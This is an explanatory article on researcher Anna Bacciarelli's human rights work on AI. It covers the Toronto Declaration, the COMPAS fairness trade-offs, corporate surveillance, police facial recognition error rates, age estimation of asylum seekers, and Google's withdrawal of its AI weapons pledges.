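# Anna Bacciarelli on AI, surveillance and human rights

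## Bacciarelli's career and the Toronto Declaration of 2018

Anna Bacciarelli is the senior artificial intelligence researcher at Human Rights Watch and leads its AI research across all countries and sectors. According to Human Rights Watch's staff page, *Anna Bacciarelli*, she set up Amnesty International's global AI research programme in 2016. She was Amnesty's first researcher on AI and algorithmic accountability, the study of who is responsible for decisions made by software. She later ran AI grantmaking at the Open Society Foundations, a philanthropic network, and joined Human Rights Watch in 2022. Human Rights Watch also credits her, on an earlier version of the page, with leading the research behind Amnesty's call for a ban on facial recognition surveillance.

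Bacciarelli co-founded REAL ML (Research, Engagement, Advocacy and Lived Experience in Machine Learning), a network of researchers and practitioners who work on algorithmic accountability. Code for Science and Society supports the network's operations. Its *REAL ML* names Bacciarelli and Vidushi Marda as co-executive directors and describes the network's aim as pooling expertise across institutions, disciplines and regions.

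Human rights organisations usually publish under the organisation's name, so it is hard to tell what any one person contributed. The Toronto Declaration of 2018 is an exception because its website names the people who drafted it. The Declaration is a civil society statement that applies the rights to equality and non-discrimination to machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of a programmer writing them. Its argument is based on two bodies of rules that differ in legal force.

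### The law behind the Declaration

International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect and protect rights such as privacy, equality and free assembly. The central treaty for the Declaration is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 2 obliges each state party to secure the Covenant's rights to everyone in its territory without distinction. Article 26 goes further and prohibits discrimination in any field that public authorities regulate.

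The Covenant does not define discrimination, so the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors it, supplied a definition in *General comment No. 18* (1989). Discrimination is any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference, on a ground such as race, sex or religion, with "the purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. Because the definition includes effects, a state can breach the rule without anyone intending to. This matters for software because there is usually no such intent when a model picks up a pattern from old records.

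The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to companies, which do not ratify treaties. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed this standard in a 2011 resolution, as Backer (2024) recounts in *The UNGP*. Under the first Principle in the United Nations text, states must protect people against abuse by businesses, through legislation and adjudication among other means. Companies should respect human rights and remedy the harm they do. Their main tool is human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing, reducing and reporting the harm a business may do to people's rights. Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 17* divides this process into assessing impacts, acting on the findings, tracking the response and communicating the result. Due diligence covers harm that a company causes or contributes to, as well as harm directly linked to its products through a business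 relationship. A firm that sells risk-scoring software therefore has to look at what its customers do with the scores.

The Covenant binds states because they ratified it, but the Guiding Principles have no such basis. A UN body endorsed them, no company signed them, and they do not change states' existing obligations under international law. A company becomes legally bound when a state writes comparable duties into its own law.

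### How the drafters worked, and why they chose existing law

Amnesty led the project with Access Now, the digital rights group that organises the annual RightsCon conference. The Declaration's *Authors* page lists five lead drafters: Bacciarelli and Joe Westby of Amnesty, and Fanny Hidvegi, Estelle Massé and Drew Mitnick of Access Now. They wrote the original document, oversaw the collaborative drafting and coordinated publication. A seven-member steering committee helped set the scope and content. It included Solon Barocas of Cornell University, a scholar of fairness in machine learning, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Privacy International.

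On 15 May 2018, about thirty people met at Element AI's Toronto offices to discuss the declaration's main points and edit sections of it. Most came from civil society and universities, but a Facebook policy manager and an official of the UN Human Rights Office also took part. Amnesty and Access Now launched the declaration at RightsCon the next day. Access Now (2018) named Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation as its first endorsers.

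Governments, companies and mixed groups were all writing ethical principles for AI at the time. Amnesty's account in OpenGlobalRights, *New human rights principles on artificial intelligence*, gives one reason for not adding to them. Some participants in the debate had begun to argue that AI ethics should depend on culture, which would have allowed different levels of protection for a technology that crosses borders easily. *Human rights and AI*, on the Declaration's website, gives a second reason, which is that ethical principles are not "universal, measurable or enforceable", whereas human rights law has definitions and procedures for holding violators to account. IT World Canada's *RightsCon report* records a practical advantage as well. Dinah PoKempner, then general counsel of Human Rights Watch, told a session at the conference that much of the language came from the Covenant, and that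 this was key to reaching consensus.

The reasoning is sound for states but weaker for companies. The Declaration itself is non-binding, and its demands on companies rest mainly on the Guiding Principles, which are also voluntary. In the launch statement, however, Bacciarelli described the standards as resting on "binding human rights laws", and Access Now called the framework legally binding. Not everyone accepts that existing rights are enough. The legal scholar Yuval Shany has since written a white paper, published by the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, on the need for an international AI bill of human rights.

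### Duties, responsibilities and remedy

The full text, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, follows the legal distinction between states and companies in its wording. It refers to states' "duties" and companies' "responsibilities", and mostly uses "must" for states and "should" for companies.

The Toronto Declaration's broadest rule for states, in paragraph 29, is that they must not use tools that discriminate or lead to discriminatory outcomes, or require companies to use them. To comply, a state has to investigate a system for discrimination before developing or buying it where possible, before using it, and throughout its life. The Declaration suggests impact assessments, pre-release trials, independent expert review and audits in live use. Those audits should look for feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape the data that later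 seem to confirm them. States should also disclose where public bodies use machine learning, explain how the systems reach decisions, and provide independent oversight, by judges when necessary. They should avoid "black box" systems that are hard to scrutinize, and never use them in high-risk contexts. A state that hires a contractor keeps its own obligations and should require the contractor to carry out human rights due diligence. States also have to protect people from discrimination by private companies, including through binding laws.

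The Toronto Declaration sets out three steps of due diligence for companies. First, a company should identify possible discriminatory outcomes, including indirect ones, where a rule looks neutral but puts a group at a disadvantage, and consult the people affected. Second, it should correct the model and the choice of training data, submit systems that carry a significant risk to third-party audit, and track what happens after release. If the risk is too high or impossible to mitigate, it should not deploy the system in that context. Third, it should publish the risks and the specific instances of discrimination it has found. Where there is a risk of discrimination, this may include publishing technical specifications and samples of the training data.

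The section on remedy addresses a difficulty particular to software. People may not know how a system reached a decision about them, and the organization using it may be unable to explain. The declaration therefore says that companies should create visible, independent processes for redress and make named roles responsible for them. States should make clear who is legally liable for a decision and provide reparation, such as compensation, sanctions and guarantees that the harm will not recur. IT World Canada's reporter remarked that the drafters had not spelled out the remedies. The published text does list forms of reparation, but it sets no procedure or time limit for obtaining them.

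### The ProPublica case

The Toronto Declaration also calls on states to "act cautiously" with machine learning in the justice system, citing in a footnote a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica. Bacciarelli cited the same investigation in an interview with IT World Canada at the launch. ProPublica had examined COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Judges in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

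*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters matched COMPAS scores to court records and checked who was arrested again within two years. They calculated error rates for 7,214 defendants, treating every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
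| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica took the two middle rows as evidence of bias. Northpointe cited the last row in reply, arguing that a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same thing for Black and white defendants, and that the unequal errors followed from scoring groups with different distributions of risk. In response, ProPublica accepted that more Black defendants would be expected in the higher-risk category but held that this was "not the whole story". It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who observed that a score can be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

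The Toronto Declaration does not specify which of these measures a state or company should use. This omission is a serious objection to a document that bans discriminatory tools outright. Paragraph 29 rules out COMPAS if the standard is equal error rates, but COMPAS comes close to passing if the standard is equal predictive value.

Nor could the drafters have demanded both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the relation that ties the measures together:

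FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with p = 0.5, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 200 of the 500 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 40%. In the group with p = 0.3, the tool flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and, at the same PPV, 120 of the 700 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of about 17%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a non-reoffender in the first group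 is more than twice as likely to be flagged. Raising the second group's false positive rate to 40% would mean flagging 160 more of its non-reoffenders, and only 39% of the flags in that group would then be correct.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version. They required that a given score correspond to the same probability of reoffending in each group, that reoffenders receive the same average score in each group, and that non-reoffenders do too. All three conditions can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect, and they can hold approximately only if one of those cases is close to true. The proof also applies to human decision-makers, so the conflict would remain without the software.

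The base rate is disputed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica had assembled its data, which had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. A more serious problem is that the records count arrests, and nobody has reliable figures on who commits crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, applied causal methods to the same data and found that the records were racially biased and that models like COMPAS made the bias worse. They argue that fairness constraints can correct for distorted arrest data and need not reduce accuracy. This criticism doesn't affect the algebra, which holds for any outcome one chooses to measure. It does weaken Northpointe's defence, because if police arrest one group more readily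 for the same conduct, predicting arrests equally well for each group is little evidence of equal treatment. But without reliable data on offending, it is also hard to confirm that a constrained model predicts crime better.

### What a legal test can add

Human rights law has a test for whether a disparity is acceptable. The Human Rights Committee ended its 1989 comment by stating that different treatment is not discrimination if the criteria are reasonable and objective and the aim is legitimate under the Covenant. The Declaration cites paragraphs 7 and 12 of that comment but omits this passage, paragraph 13, which bears most directly on disputes like the one over COMPAS. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a similar test used by the European Court of Human Rights, under which a measure fails if it pursues no legitimate aim or if its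 means are disproportionate to that aim.

Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, explain how UK discrimination law applies to automated decisions. A statistical disparity can open a case of indirect discrimination, and the decision-maker may then justify the rule as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Courts consider whether less discriminatory alternatives existed, which can include dropping the algorithm. UK law allows no such defence for direct discrimination, however good the motive.

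Applying the test to a tool like COMPAS brings in facts that neither side's preferred measure includes. Public safety is a legitimate aim, so the argument would depend on how well the score serves it. ProPublica found the score correct 61% of the time, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put its maximum accuracy at around 65%, about the same as that of people with no criminal justice expertise. That is a small benefit to weigh against a false positive rate nearly twice as high in one group as in the other. A court could also ask whether arrest is an acceptable proxy for crime, and weigh the liberty of a person wrongly detained against the harm done by a person wrongly released.

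The test does not give developers a numerical target. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) points out that under EU law a system can satisfy a fairness metric and still be unlawful, or put a group at a disadvantage and still be lawful, because lawfulness depends on all the circumstances of the case. Sargeant and Magnusson add that UK courts tend to resist fixed statistical thresholds. They also note that a lender can reject applicants for owning an Android phone without breaking UK discrimination law, since neither spending habits nor poverty is a protected characteristic. An official who carries out the impact assessment that the Declaration recommends therefore still has to choose what to measure. The drafters could have reduced this problem, though not solved it, by requiring whoever deploys a system to publish its error rates for each group and defend the choice of measure.

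### Influence

The Declaration's influence is easiest to trace in civil society and academic writing. Its *Supporting material* page lists later texts, "many of which borrow from or mention" it, including reports from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the free-expression group Article 19. Cachat-Rosset and Klarsfeld (2023) quoted it in an evaluation of AI guidelines on diversity and inclusion, but credited it to Human Rights Watch. Amnesty and Access Now led the work, while Human Rights Watch endorsed the text and had a researcher at the drafting day.

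The Declaration's influence on binding law is harder to establish. The Council of Europe later drafted a convention on AI. Amnesty's *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024) welcomed it as the first binding human rights instrument on the subject. The convention and the Declaration draw on the same body of law, so a resemblance between them is weak evidence that the Declaration influenced the convention.

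Technology companies were wary of the Declaration. At the launch, Microsoft's deputy general counsel, Steve Crown, called it a "hugely important step" but warned against pre-emptive regulation. A year later, in *Ethical AI principles won't solve a human rights crisis* (2019), Amnesty reported that even company representatives who had helped with the wording had avoided endorsing it publicly, some saying that "it would be used against them to hold them accountable".

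## Company data collection and facial recognition, 2019 to 2026

The Toronto Declaration dealt with discrimination by particular systems. Amnesty International's *Surveillance Giants* (November 2019) went further, arguing that Google and Facebook cannot respect the right to privacy while they keep what Amnesty calls a surveillance-based business model. The companies offer free online services, collect and analyse data about users, and charge advertisers to reach chosen groups, but they do not sell the data itself. The report credits no author, and Facebook addressed its reply to "Tanya and Joe". There is no sign that Bacciarelli wrote the report, so the argument is best credited to Amnesty as a whole.

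### Amnesty's argument about Google and Facebook

Amnesty begins by reporting that in 2019 Facebook's main platform had 2.45 billion monthly users, Google handled over 90% of internet searches, and more than 2.5 billion active devices ran Google's Android system. Facebook also collected information outside its own platform through its Like button, which appeared on 8.4 million websites in 2018 and sent Facebook data about visitors whether or not they had an account. Amnesty cites a study in which an idle Android phone sent Google 900 data points in 24 hours.

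The companies can use these records to infer things that users never told them. Encryption may hide a message's content, but the time, place and recipient still reveal a good deal. Amnesty argued that models could use such data to infer a person's political views or sexual orientation, and that other firms had already used it to control who saw rental adverts and who qualified for loans. The harm therefore extends beyond privacy to equality. Amnesty also saw harm to freedom of opinion and thought, because the same profiles allow hidden political targeting. It cited Cambridge Analytica, which used data harvested from 87 million Facebook profiles.

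Under human rights law, an interference with privacy must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. UN experts have concluded that indiscriminate state surveillance fails this test, because nobody can assess whether it is necessary in each person's case. Amnesty applied the same reasoning to companies. It also did not accept that users' consent solves the problem. EU data protection law requires consent to be freely given, and people have no real chance to refuse tracking if they must accept it to use services they can hardly avoid.

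Facebook rejected the comparison with states. Its privacy director replied that nobody has to sign up and that advertising pays for a service that lets billions of people speak and associate freely. Amnesty itself had used Facebook adverts to raise money. Facebook also denied inferring sexual orientation or building profiles of people without accounts. Google sent Amnesty information about its policies. Both companies disputed the findings, according to Amnesty's launch statement, *Facebook and Google's pervasive surveillance poses an unprecedented danger to human rights*.

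Facebook has a point that a government, unlike an advertising company, can detain people because of what it learns about them, so a rule developed for intelligence agencies does not automatically apply to companies. Amnesty correctly answered that the right to privacy also protects people from companies, but that does not settle how much data collection is proportionate. Facebook's appeal to choice is weak for people without accounts, since Facebook conceded in its letter that it may receive information about them. For account holders, the strength of that appeal depends on whether they can realistically leave.

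Amnesty's demands were meant to make that choice real. As a first step, it wanted governments to stop companies from requiring people to consent to data collection for advertising before they could use a service. It also wanted a right not to be tracked, better-resourced regulators, mandatory human rights due diligence, and interoperability between services, so that people could switch without losing their contacts. It warned that breaking up the companies would fail unless the business model changed too. Compensation claims are also limited, because people often cannot find out what a company did with their data, and data that others have copied is hard to get back.

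### The call to ban facial recognition

People have even less choice about being filmed by a street camera. In June 2020, while American police were using facial recognition to identify protesters, Amnesty International called for a ban on the technology for mass surveillance by police and other state agencies. The ban would cover "use, development, production, sale and export". A ban on use alone would leave companies free to build such systems in one country and sell them to the police of another. Human Rights Watch's biography of Bacciarelli links her research to this call, but does not specify which evidence she supplied or who wrote the text of the call.

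In 2021, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch drafted an open letter with Access Now and three other groups, and more than 170 organisations supported it, Amnesty reported. The letter doesn't list individual drafters, and Bacciarelli joined Human Rights Watch only the following year. It covers more than the 2020 call, adding recognition by a person's voice or walk, and private operators such as shops and stadiums. Its main target is one-to-many matching, which picks a person out of a larger group. The drafters were concerned about one-to-one matching, such as unlocking a phone, mainly where it creates large databases that someone could reuse. They asked for a ban instead of a moratorium because they expected that further study would only confirm their objections.

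Both texts make an argument about error and bias. Amnesty cited the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had measured higher false positive rates for women and African Americans. It also cited Georgetown University researchers, who found that Black people were more likely to be in American police face databases. Even software equally accurate for everyone would therefore affect them more.

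The other argument is against mass identification itself. A camera that checks every passer-by processes sensitive data about people who are not suspected of anything, which Amnesty holds is never proportionate. People who expect the police to recognise them may also stay away from protests. This objection still applies if the systems become more accurate, which according to the letter would only "perfect them as instruments of surveillance". Supporters of the ban can therefore accept that error rates have fallen, but they then have to show that identification itself does enough harm to outweigh the benefits.

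### How often the alerts are wrong

Live facial recognition scans the faces of people passing a camera and immediately compares them with a watchlist. Almost none of those people are on the list, so even a small error rate can produce more false alerts than true ones. Suppose a system scans 100,000 faces, 10 of which are on the watchlist. If it detects 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are correct.

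| False alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 6,000 | 9 | 17 | 35% |
| 1 in 315,000 | 9 | 0.3 | 97% |

The middle row is close to what the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found in 2023 when it tested the London Metropolitan Police's software with a watchlist of 10,000 people. The last row uses the rate the force reported for its operations in the year to September 2025.

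In July 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published a study of six of the force's trials. Of the 42 alerts they could assess, they could verify only 8 (19%) as correct. The police preferred to divide the errors by the number of faces scanned, getting an error rate of about 0.1%. Both figures can be right because they have different denominators, and the choice between them resembles the COMPAS dispute over which error rate to use. A passer-by may care most about the small chance of a false alert, but an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know how often an alert is correct.

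Even with human review, most stops in the Essex study were mistaken. Operators dismissed 16 of the 42 alerts and judged the other 26 credible. Officers lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person.

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces and reported 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. More than 99% of alerts were correct, compared with 19% in the Essex sample. The comparison is not exact, because the software, the watchlists and the way of counting all differ, but it is hard to argue that most alerts in London are still wrong. Police cannot tell from live operations how many wanted people the cameras missed, and a stricter matching threshold reduces false alerts but also misses more wanted people.

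The evidence on bias is less reassuring, since eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to establish a rate for each group, and doing so would also require knowing how many people from each group walked past the cameras. The 2023 laboratory test found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the threshold police used, but more false matches for Black faces at lower thresholds. An officer's choice of threshold can therefore determine whether the system discriminates.

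### Regulation or a ban

Police defend live facial recognition by citing its results and safeguards. The Metropolitan Police attributed 962 arrests to it in that year, roughly one for every 3,300 faces scanned. After an alert, an officer decides whether to stop the person. The system immediately deletes the facial data of people who trigger no alert, and the force deletes the watchlist within 24 hours. These are substantial benefits and protections, although a count of arrests does not show how many suspects officers would have found by other means. The 2021 letter dismissed the benefits as "always" outweighed without trying to measure them.

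False alerts can still harm people. In February 2024, the facial recognition system mistook Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker in London, for someone else, and officers stopped him and asked for his fingerprints. Even a low error rate can produce many false alerts if police scan many more people.

Those who favour regulation would set legal limits on where police may use the cameras and whom they may look for. In Britain, the Court of Appeal supported part of this approach in 2020, when it found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, mainly because its rules gave officers too much discretion over watchlists and locations. The court also rejected the claim that the interference with the claimant's privacy was disproportionate, which is hard to reconcile with Amnesty's view that such scanning can never be proportionate. The EU chose limits with exceptions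 rather than a complete ban.

The strongest reply from supporters of a ban is that limits tend to loosen. In *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees*, Human Rights Watch points to the Metropolitan Police, whose trial of facial recognition grew over a decade into widespread use. A written rule can slow such growth only if someone enforces it. In August 2025 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, said the force's policy was unlawful because it was incompatible with the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. This was the regulator's position in a court case that Thompson had helped to bring, not a ruling.

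In May 2026 the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time. Losing anonymity at a protest may discourage people from taking part in politics, even if the system makes few errors, so this use matters more to the mass identification argument than another operation in a shopping street would. The police could reply that checking faces against a short watchlist of people wanted for violence is different from recording who attended, but the public has to trust that the list is as narrow as the police say.

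The UK has no statute specific to police facial recognition, so forces rely on general policing powers, data protection law and human rights law. The government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025 and plans to legislate. A law could resolve much of the dispute over police discretion by defining who may go on a watchlist, requiring independent approval and making forces publish errors by ethnic group. It could not satisfy people who object to scanning without suspicion unless it banned the practice in most public places.

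### Estimating the age of young asylum seekers

Bacciarelli's most recent work on face analysis concerns facial age estimation, which estimates a person's age from a photograph without identifying them. Developers train the software on photographs of people whose ages they know. The British government announced in July 2025 that it would use the method on asylum seekers whose claim to be under 18 is in doubt. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned start at the border. A child whom officials mistakenly treat as an adult may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers, and may face detention and removal.

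Human Rights Watch objected at once. *UK Plans AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum* (2025) noted that companies had tested the software in shops and pubs by checking whether customers looked under 25. That test leaves a wide margin for error, which disappears when deciding whether someone is 17 or 19. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch and Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, prepared an open letter from 63 organisations, *UK: Home Office Should Halt AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum* (2026). The letter asked for the test results, the source of the training images and a way for young people to contest an estimate.

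The accompanying Human Rights Watch article has no byline. The best evidence that Bacciarelli wrote it is that *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation for child asylum seekers*, by the immigration law service EIN, attributes sentences from it to her. She also said under her own name in Foxglove's *More than 60 groups tell Home Office to stop* (2026) that the government "needs to scrap these plans".

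Her criticism relies partly on the government's own tests. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked Home Office evaluation, dated April 2025, of seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly visa and residence permit photographs. According to its *Methodology*, Lighthouse Reports also analysed NIST's data on software from Cognitec, the German company that won the contract. The leaked evaluation focuses on the best-performing supplier, which may or may not be Cognitec.

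| Test | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office, best supplier | 17-year-olds | Average estimate over 18 |
| Home Office, best supplier | Sub-Saharan African males | Average error twice that of other groups |
| Home Office, best supplier | Sub-Saharan African girls under 18 | Average error of 4.6 years |
| NIST, Cognitec | 16-year-olds, border photographs | More than two-thirds judged adult |
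| NIST, Cognitec | 16-year-olds, better-quality interview photographs | More than one-third judged adult |
| NIST, Cognitec | 16-year-olds born in West Africa | More than half judged adult |
| NIST, Cognitec | 16-year-olds born in Eastern Europe | Less than a quarter judged adult |

People from Sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group in British age disputes in 2025, while Europeans made up less than 2%. The software therefore performs worst on the people most likely to be assessed by it. Sex had no consistent effect in the Cognitec data. Boys fared worse in the border photographs and girls in the interview photographs.

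Treating everyone with an estimated age below 24 as a child would reduce the danger to children, because the software would misjudge fewer of them in every group, but it would also put more adults in accommodation and schools meant for children. The relative gap between groups would widen too, because errors fall much faster for Eastern Europeans as the cut-off rises. A West African 16-year-old is more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to count as an adult at a cut-off of 18, and more than ten times as likely at 24.

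The Home Office admits that performance varies with ethnicity, skin tone and sex, and that even the best systems have an error margin of about 2.5 years around the ages of 16 to 18. It defends the plan by saying that the estimate will be advisory. Officers will not use it when they already accept that a person is a child. Under the present rule, they treat someone as an adult without further enquiry only if two of them independently find that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest an age significantly over 18. In other doubtful cases, the person goes to a local authority as a child. The government does have a real problem with adults claiming to be children. *Home Office unveils plans to implement facial age estimation technology at border* (Winson, 2026) reports that officials assessed more than 6,400 people who claimed to be children in the year to March 2026 and found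 43% to be adults.

Officers' own judgement of age is a poor standard of comparison. According to EIN, in the second half of 2025 officials classed as adults at least 326 people who were later assessed to be children. In Context's *UK use of AI age estimation tech on migrants fuels rights fears*, a man from central Africa recalls that border officials put his age at 26 when he was 16 because he was tall. Software might have helped in some cases like his, because a program that analyses only the face would not take height into account.

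The useful test would therefore compare officers working alone with officers who see the estimate. Bacciarelli doubts that keeping the estimate advisory offers much protection. In Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* she cites automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer over their own judgement. Software that tends to overestimate teenagers' ages is also likely to confirm an officer's mistaken suspicion that a 17-year-old is an adult. The rule requiring two officers to agree would protect the child less if both had seen the same estimate.

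The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review its testing and trial reports. In October 2026 the department was still refusing to publish its impact assessments, according to Foxglove's *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026), a campaign page addressed to the home secretary.

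## Generative AI, Google's AI principles and gig work, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Baidu had released their own products using generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Bacciarelli gave her fullest account of the subject in *Pandora's Box*, a May 2023 interview with Human Rights Watch. She saw the technology largely as an extension of older problems with AI: surveillance, discrimination and a lack of accountability when things go wrong.

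### The 2023 interview

Bacciarelli began with who controls the technology. Building these products takes so much data, computing power and money that only very large or well-funded companies can do it, so a few firms with commercial interests were deciding how the technology would develop. They were also racing to release products that she considered unsafe for general use.

Her next concern was training data. OpenAI had not disclosed what it used to train its newest model, GPT-4. It had trained an earlier model, GPT-3, on text scraped from many websites, including Reddit boards. The writers usually had not agreed to this use, did not know about it and had no clear way to have their words removed. Online content also over-represents men and richer countries, and a model trained on it reproduces the imbalance.

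Bacciarelli warned that chatbots make false statements in a fluent, conversational tone that encourages trust. She mentioned a judge in Colombia who had consulted ChatGPT while preparing a judgment, and a Belgian woman who said her husband had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. These cases illustrate possible harms but are not enough to establish how common they are. She also cited a Time magazine investigation into Sama, a company OpenAI had hired to label data. Sama's workers in Kenya sifted through toxic material, some for less than $2 an hour.

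She wanted companies to show that they had identified and reduced the risks to human rights before releasing a product, and to answer for any harm it caused. She also wanted independent reviewers to be able to examine the training data, the values behind the design, and the content moderation, and governments to turn the UN Guiding Principles into binding law for all technology companies. Early assessment is difficult to do in full because nobody can predict everything people will do with a general-purpose chatbot, so outside scrutiny after release matters at least as much.

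Most of her factual claims still hold in late 2026. Models are far more capable than those of 2023, but they still sometimes confidently give false answers when they lack the information, and some do so much more often than others. Her complaint that users could not see a chatbot's sources applies less now because many chatbots search the web and link to what they find, though readers still have to check that the linked page supports the answer.

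She also said that anyone with a computer or smartphone could use these tools, but that the dominance of English limited their reach. The tools are even more accessible now. Her point about English needs qualifying, because leading chatbots work in many languages, although they still learn mostly from English text. Only a few rich companies can build the leading models, but anyone with suitable hardware can download and run capable ones, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This gives users more control over how they run a model, but they still don't learn whose data went into it.

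### Web scraping and privacy

In the interview, Bacciarelli mostly framed the privacy problem as questions about notice and removal. Amnesty International goes much further in *Violations in the Shell* (2026). It argues that stand-alone products built on unlawful web scraping (the bulk copying of website data by software) depend on "mass invasions of privacy by design", and it wants governments to prohibit them. The briefing covers tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, and draws on research, press reports and product documents.

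Amnesty bases its legal argument on the principle that information keeps some protection after a person shares it publicly, so scraping must pass the same privacy test that Amnesty applied to Google and Facebook in 2019. Amnesty says that developers chose mass scraping, since they could have built small language models, which need less data and are often trained on material specific to one industry or place.

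Under Bacciarelli's proposals, a company might keep a scraped dataset if it could justify its use to independent reviewers, whereas Amnesty would ban the product. But Amnesty's conclusion depends heavily on the word "unlawful". In the same briefing, Amnesty accepts that a violation may depend on consent, on whether the use serves a legitimate interest, and on whether people can exercise their data protection rights. These questions must be answered case by case, which makes a general ban harder to defend.

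Small models are also only a partial answer. Developers train many of them on scraped text or on the output of larger models, and a specialised model cannot do everything people use a general chatbot for. Amnesty also compares scraping with facial recognition, but police use facial recognition to identify individuals, while training mainly extracts patterns from the writing of millions of people. The comparison is closer when a model memorises personal details and repeats them. Companies still have no good answer to Bacciarelli's question about removal, because deleting a record from a dataset does not erase what a trained model has learned from it.

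### Google drops its pledges

In 2023, Bacciarelli used Google as her example of self-regulation. The company had said it would not release AI products whose purpose contravened human rights, and she replied that relying on such principles "puts too much trust in self-governance".

Google had written its AI principles under pressure from its own staff over Project Maven, a programme in which it developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the following month. In June 2018 Pichai announced the principles, which Google called "concrete standards".

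Google's *AI Principles* listed four kinds of technology that the company would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies mainly intended to injure people
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies built for purposes that conflict with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

The list still allowed Google to go ahead with a risky technology if the company believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the harm. Google continued to work with the military on cybersecurity, training and recruitment, and it warned that the list "may evolve".

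On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list, including its specific pledges on weapons and surveillance. In the new wording, reported by Quartz, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with user goals, social responsibility, and principles of international law and human rights. Human rights, previously a limit on what Google would build, became one of several things its processes should take into account.

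Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika gave the company's reasons in a blog post. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes them as describing a "global competition" for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, Google also said its product policies and terms of use would still prohibit some uses, such as illegal ones. Google (2026) confirmed in its next report on responsible AI that the revised principles still guided its work a year later.

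Human Rights Watch responded in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons*, and OdishaBytes' *Google's Willingness To Develop AI For Weapons Raises Concerns* (2025) attributes the main statements in that response to Bacciarelli. She argued that if a leading company can suddenly abandon its own limits, voluntary guidelines are "not a substitute for regulation and enforceable law". Human Rights Watch acknowledged that it was unclear how closely Google had followed the old principles, but noted that employees could at least cite them when they objected to a project. The response overstated the old pledge on surveillance by describing it as a ban on AI whose primary purpose was surveillance. Google had ruled out only surveillance that violated international norms.

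Google could withdraw its AI principles as quickly as it had produced them, about two months after the staff petition, but a company cannot withdraw a statute. One objection to relying on law is that it can be slow, and Bacciarelli said in 2023 that lawmakers were struggling to keep pace. Regulators can still act quickly under existing law. Italy blocked ChatGPT over data protection concerns within months of its release, and OpenAI then strengthened the product's privacy controls.

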